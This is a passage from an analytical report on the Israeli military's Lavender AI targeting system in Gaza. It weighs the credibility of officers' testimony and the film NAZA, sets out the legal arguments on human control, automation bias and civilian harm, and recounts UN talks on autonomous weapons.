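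The argument is much weaker against the testimony about Lavender itself. Analysts use Lavender at the first stage, so people who worked there are well placed to say how closely anyone checked a marking. Some of the 2024 testimony also comes from beyond that stage. A. served in a target operation room, and other sources described how bombs were chosen and what the air force told officers after a strike. If an officer at the second stage approved names as quickly as B. says he did, the later stages would mostly review how to attack a man already accepted as a militant.

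It is also unclear how the official could know where the interviewees had served. Two weeks earlier, on 11 September, the IDF said that nobody could verify whether they had served in the army at all. By 1 October it claimed more cautiously that the interviewees "usually" refer to the initial stages, according to Ben Kimon. The IDF could infer this from what they say in the film, but the official had not seen all of the film and relied on viewers, press coverage and a representative who had attended a screening.

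The IDF blames the filmmakers for this. It says they did not put their allegations to the army before release and refused its request for a copy, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). By contrast, the Guardian had sent the IDF questions in April 2024, and the IDF's statement answered them. The IDF also complains that the film gives no dates, places, targets or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, and cites no directives or records from the time. Withholding these details may protect the interviewees, but it is a serious weakness because neither the army nor another newsroom can check whether a strike happened as described.

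The IDF also accuses the filmmakers of distorting reality through manipulative editing of the interviews. Testing this would require comparing the finished film with the full recordings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' co-director Abraham clashes with Israeli journalist over Gazan deaths*, when an Israeli journalist told Abraham that the film was not complex enough, Abraham asked why the journalist had not broadcast something complex himself. Abraham's reply is a fair complaint about Israeli television, but it does not answer the journalist's objection.

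Even if every interviewee is honest, *NAZA* is only partly independent confirmation of the 2024 reports. Abraham obtained the testimony for both, and the Guardian published the reports and produced the film. Some of the six officers in the reports may be among the film's 24 insiders, so the film could add 18 to 24 new witnesses. Abraham finds sources through other sources, so they may also come from the same unit, have friends in common and have heard the same rumours.

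The Times and the Post offer more independent support because their own reporters found and questioned the sources. Some of those sources could also have spoken to Abraham, however, and the Times's finding about Lavender came from only three people. Col. Yoav's lecture and the IDF's reply to the Times come from the army itself, so neither depends on trusting an anonymous source.

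## What have lawyers, researchers and governments made of the reporting?

Lawyers and military researchers began arguing about Lavender within weeks of the April 2024 reports, though few if any of them had seen it in use. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, defended the system in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) but said he had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses it. Noah Sylvia, a critic at the London defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the IDF opens up its systems. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the two sides rely on different descriptions of the system.

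### Does a 20-second approval count as human control?

The Israeli legal scholars Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, called the reported 20-second check alarming, if accurate. But they argued that it belonged to a "very preliminary" stage, and that lawyers and other experts in a target room later review each proposed target and sometimes reject it. Schmitt similarly argues that looking at Lavender's output is one step in a series, and that nobody can judge the time an officer spends on it without knowing what the other steps involve.

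How much this helps depends on how much time the later reviewers had, which Elliott tried to estimate for the lawyers. The air force said it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. From Mimran's estimate of at most 50 lawyers on a rotating watch, Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each would then have had about 17 minutes per target, without a break, and Elliott finds careful review at that pace implausible. Cox, the former military lawyer who replied to him, said that a lawyer doesn't have to review every file, and that in large-scale combat this isn't always possible.

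Elliott's calculation is weak evidence about Lavender, because the figure of ten lawyers is a guess and the army probably knew some of those first targets before the war. But Cox's reply weakens Mimran and Dahan's argument, because if lawyers don't see every file, the army can't count on them to catch what an analyst missed after 20 seconds.

Mimran and Dahan also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is hard to resist when the machine is usually right. If nine in ten of its markings are correct, an officer who approves them all will be right nine times out of ten with no effort. He will also rarely learn of his mistakes, since the army, according to the officers, had stopped checking whom its strikes on junior militants killed. Checking more carefully takes time, and his superiors want more targets. Sylvia attributes the reported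 quick checks to a mix of automation bias, such pressure, and ordinary fatigue.

Schmitt accepts that there is a risk of undue deference to machines, but says soldiers in combat often trust their own instincts instead and commanders in particular dislike losing control of a decision. That may well be true of commanders, but it is less convincing about intelligence staff like B., who had dozens of names to get through each day and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

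Automation bias explains only part of what the officers described, though. It is a problem when someone is supposed to check and doesn't do it properly, but the officers said the army did not require them to look at the raw intelligence at all. Better training, which Mimran and Dahan recommend, could reduce the bias but would not change what the army required.

For human control to be real, Mimran and Dahan want a second authority to approve each target separately and experts to examine it in the target room, "without exceptions". The practice the officers described would fall short of that standard if later reviewers simply accepted the marking. Sylvia asks for more. He wants analysts and commanders to understand how a model reached its result and how certain it is, and to look for other evidence unless the certainty is close to 100 percent. Mimran and Dahan cite the IDF's assurance that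 the Gospel shows analysts the information behind its suggestions, but they cite no equivalent for Lavender.

Rules written for autonomous weapons would not resolve the concerns about Lavender, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes as a decision-support system. An army can obey a ban on weapons that attack without human approval by having someone approve each name, however little that person knows about it. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo therefore urge regulators to address the overlooked risks of decision-support systems as well as those of autonomous weapons.

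Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. Mimran and Dahan think Lavender is a new means of warfare and needs such a review. However, Israel has not joined the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 binds states outside it. The review would also examine the system with its intended safeguards, so it might not help if the army dropped those safeguards two weeks into a war.

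### Was the machine or the policy to blame?

On 30 November 2026, +972 published *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay in which Ben Daniel argues that the mass killing in Gaza would have been impossible without AI. Daniel recounts an exchange at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, which the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth had reported. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

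Ben Daniel calls the war a genocide. He finds the intent in the public statements of Israel's leaders and says AI was the means, because only its massive use allowed the army to kill suspected junior militants and their families on such a scale. He adds that AI gave the bombing "the appearance of thousands of discrete, legally defensible decisions", since officers could approve each strike individually.

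The testimony supports part of this, because analysts using the old procedure could not have named tens of thousands of junior militants in a few weeks. The timing fits less well. Elliott's figure of 3,600 targets in 100 hours is more than 860 a day. If the army had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, it averaged fewer than 400 a day in the month after those 100 hours, so it bombed fastest at the start, when, according to the officers, Lavender was still only an auxiliary tool.

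These counts are rough, because the army may not have meant the same thing by "target" each time and the Gospel may have produced some of the early targets before the war. Still, they suggest that AI did more to keep the bombing going after the army had used up its prepared targets than to start it. Netanyahu reportedly told Halevi, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings, which suggests that a shortage of targets would not have restrained him much.

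Sylvia writes that technology can change the speed and scale of military action, but that any failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". By the officers' account, these choices included deciding that every member of Hamas's military wing was a human target, moving Lavender's threshold, allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and preferring to bomb men at home.

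The army needed both Lavender and a permissive limit on civilian deaths to carry out these strikes. If it had used Lavender but allowed no civilian deaths, the limit Gersten recalled as typical for a low-level Islamic State commander, it could have bombed very few of the 37,000 in their family homes. Without Lavender's list, it would have found far fewer junior militants to bomb, even with a limit of 20 civilian deaths. The summary line of Abraham's article also mentions both an AI system used with little human oversight and "a permissive policy for casualties".

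The people who made the decisions are still responsible for them, but the software made a permissive rule far more dangerous, so it was not a neutral tool. Permission to kill 20 civilians along with each junior militant does far more damage when the army can identify tens of thousands of such men than when it can identify a few dozen.

### Can such tools reduce civilian harm?

Schmitt thinks systems like Lavender and the Gospel can help an army obey the law. A military with Israel's surveillance collects far more than analysts can read, and some targeting errors happen because someone overlooked or misrouted a report. Software can show analysts everything known about a person, keep it up to date, and give them more time to assess it. Schmitt says failing to use such a system would arguably be unlawful sometimes. Cox thinks it reasonable to read the IDF's use of the technology as a sign that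 it cares about complying with the law.

This is a reasonable claim about what the software could do, and nothing in the testimony refutes it. But it depends on analysts using the time they save for checking, and the officers said the army used that time to produce more targets.

Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion, though he accepts that AI could improve targeting at almost every stage. A planning model, for example, could show how different bombs would affect the people nearby, which might persuade a commander to call off a strike. But he argues that the IDF used AI "to expand and expedite" its targeting instead of refining it, and he repeated this a year later (Sylvia (2025)). He bases this on the press reports and the large number of targets. The number is weaker evidence than the reports, since prepared target lists could explain some of it.

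His point about learning from mistakes is more specific to the technology. After a strike, the army needs to find out whom it killed and feed the result back into the system. Otherwise the system will repeat its errors, and it may get worse as the people it rates become less like those it was trained on. That risk was serious in Gaza, where most people fled their homes and many changed phones. The officers said the army dropped those checks for junior militants.

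Sylvia also distinguishes precision from discrimination. A 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit is precise because it lands where the crew aims it, but its lethal radius is hundreds of metres, so it can kill many people besides the target. Ben Daniel argues that precision can even increase total harm. He says that as Israeli bombs became more accurate in the past, the number of unintended victims grew, because accuracy became an argument for using more force.

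For example, suppose an army attacks 100 people and is wrong about 10 percent of them, so it attacks ten innocent people. It then buys a better system that cuts the error rate to 5 percent. If the army is now confident enough to attack 5,000 people, it will attack 250 innocent people, 25 times as many as before, even though each decision is more reliable.

### What does the law require when someone is marked on a probability?

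Besides distinction and proportionality, the law requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful and take constant care to spare civilians. Mimran and Dahan treat these duties as customary law, which binds Israel even though it has not joined the protocol.

On **distinction**, Schmitt gives the legal standard as "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person is a lawful target, with no percentage attached. Human analysts also work with probabilities, so using a score does not by itself make an attack unlawful. That depends on what the score measures and what else the attacker knows. Elliott imagines a crude system that marks every man of fighting age who has a link to Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus, and says that killing someone on that basis alone would be "undeniably criminal". Nobody has shown that Lavender was that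 crude. But if its training data did include civil defence workers, as one source said, a high score was poor evidence that a man belonged to the military wing.

The reported 90 percent accuracy is an average for the list, so it doesn't settle the question either. An officer who sees only that a man is marked cannot tell whether the man scored near the top or just above the threshold, and so does not know how strong the grounds are for attacking him.

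Schmitt's defence also depends on disputed facts. He follows the IDF in describing Lavender as a database with no "predictive" function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join an armed group. This description omits the score that, according to the officers, rates how likely a person is to be a member already. Col. Yoav's lecture supports the officers on this point, which considerably weakens this part of Schmitt's argument.

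The officers' testimony is most legally damaging on the duty to take precautions. Schmitt himself says that some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take very little time to verify, whereas a suspected fighter not currently in a firefight demands "far greater effort". A supposed junior militant at home with his family is plainly closer to the second case. The officers said hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, so the army often had time to check more than his sex. If it could feasibly have checked further and chose not to, it breached this duty even when the man turned out to be a militant.

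Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, said that attacking people at home without confirming how many civilians were present seems to overlook the duty to take precautions. This objection also depends on the testimony, although the IDF's partial concession about its estimates makes it more credible.

A numerical limit on civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself. Sylvia notes that the United States used a similar cut-off in Iraq and Afghanistan, though he says the IDF tolerated far more deaths. But the law of proportionality requires a judgement about each strike, and a commander who only checks that the number is below 20 has not made one. C. said the army did not want to waste precision bombs on unimportant militants. The army will struggle to argue that killing a man justified 15 or 20 civilian deaths if it did not think he was important enough for an expensive bomb.

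The IDF could answer that thousands of junior militants together made up the force it had to defeat, and that many strikes were expected to kill fewer people than the limit allowed. A court would need the records of individual strikes to test these claims. The Times separately reported a limit of 20, so this criticism does not rest only on Abraham's sources, but that reporting does not show how commanders weighed each case.

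Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, worries about how AI affects such judgements over time. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), she points out that terms like "feasible precautions" and "excessive" are open standards that commanders have to interpret reasonably, and that AI can shape how they do so. If everyone in a target room approves names after 20 seconds, spending an hour on one may start to look unreasonable.

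Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a legal and technical analysis of Lavender in June 2026. They discussed it that September in an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org (Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*). They conclude that using Lavender with the scores and movable threshold the officers described leads to systematic violations of the laws of war.

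If they are right, wrongly marked civilians are a predictable result of the method, not accidents. But Woodcock says everyone above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes", which leaves out the human approval that even the officers described. How systematic the violations were depends on whether that approval added as little as B. said. Rehak also cites journalism, including Abraham's article, for what is known about the data, so the analysis is not independent evidence of how the army used Lavender.

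Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) depends less on the six officers' accounts, because the group also used Col. Yoav's lecture and data it found on the army's evacuation website. According to *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), Human Rights Watch found that four Israeli tools use "faulty data and inexact approximations", and raised concerns about both distinction and precautions. Faulty data would be a problem even if B. had exaggerated how quickly he worked. But it establishes only a risk of unlawful attacks, because a careful analyst could catch a bad marking before anyone acted on it.

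The IDF told the Times that treating a Lavender listing as confirmation would breach its protocols. If the officers were telling the truth but were breaking those rules, the breach would not clear Israel, because, as Schmitt notes, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their authority. It could, however, affect which individuals were to blame.

### How did governments and the UN respond?

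The White House national security spokesman, John Kirby, told CNN that the United States was looking into Israel's use of Lavender, UPI reported on 7 April 2024. According to *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, a group of UN experts on 15 April deplored the "purported" use of AI in Gaza to commit "domicide", the mass destruction of homes. Such experts work independently and do not speak for the UN's member states.

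The UN's best-known talks on AI in war, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they don't cover decision-support systems like Lavender. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, has tried to broaden the category to "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", but the states in the talks have not adopted her definition.

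An expert group on autonomous weapons finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, its chair told a United Nations preparatory committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening the report. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Critics find much the same qualities missing in Lavender, so dropping them from the talks on autonomous weapons makes states less likely to demand them soon of decision-support systems.

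In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed doing so. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

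The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

Decision-support systems are more likely to get attention in a separate, broader UN discussion of AI in the military domain, which the General Assembly set up under resolution 80/58. It held informal exchanges, not treaty negotiations, in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, bases its recommendations to states partly on the group's research on Israel's digital tools in Gaza. That research began from what the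 group called "extensive reporting" on the tools, so journalism about Gaza reached the UN discussion, although the group did not single out the Guardian. No government has said that the Lavender reports changed its position in either set of talks.
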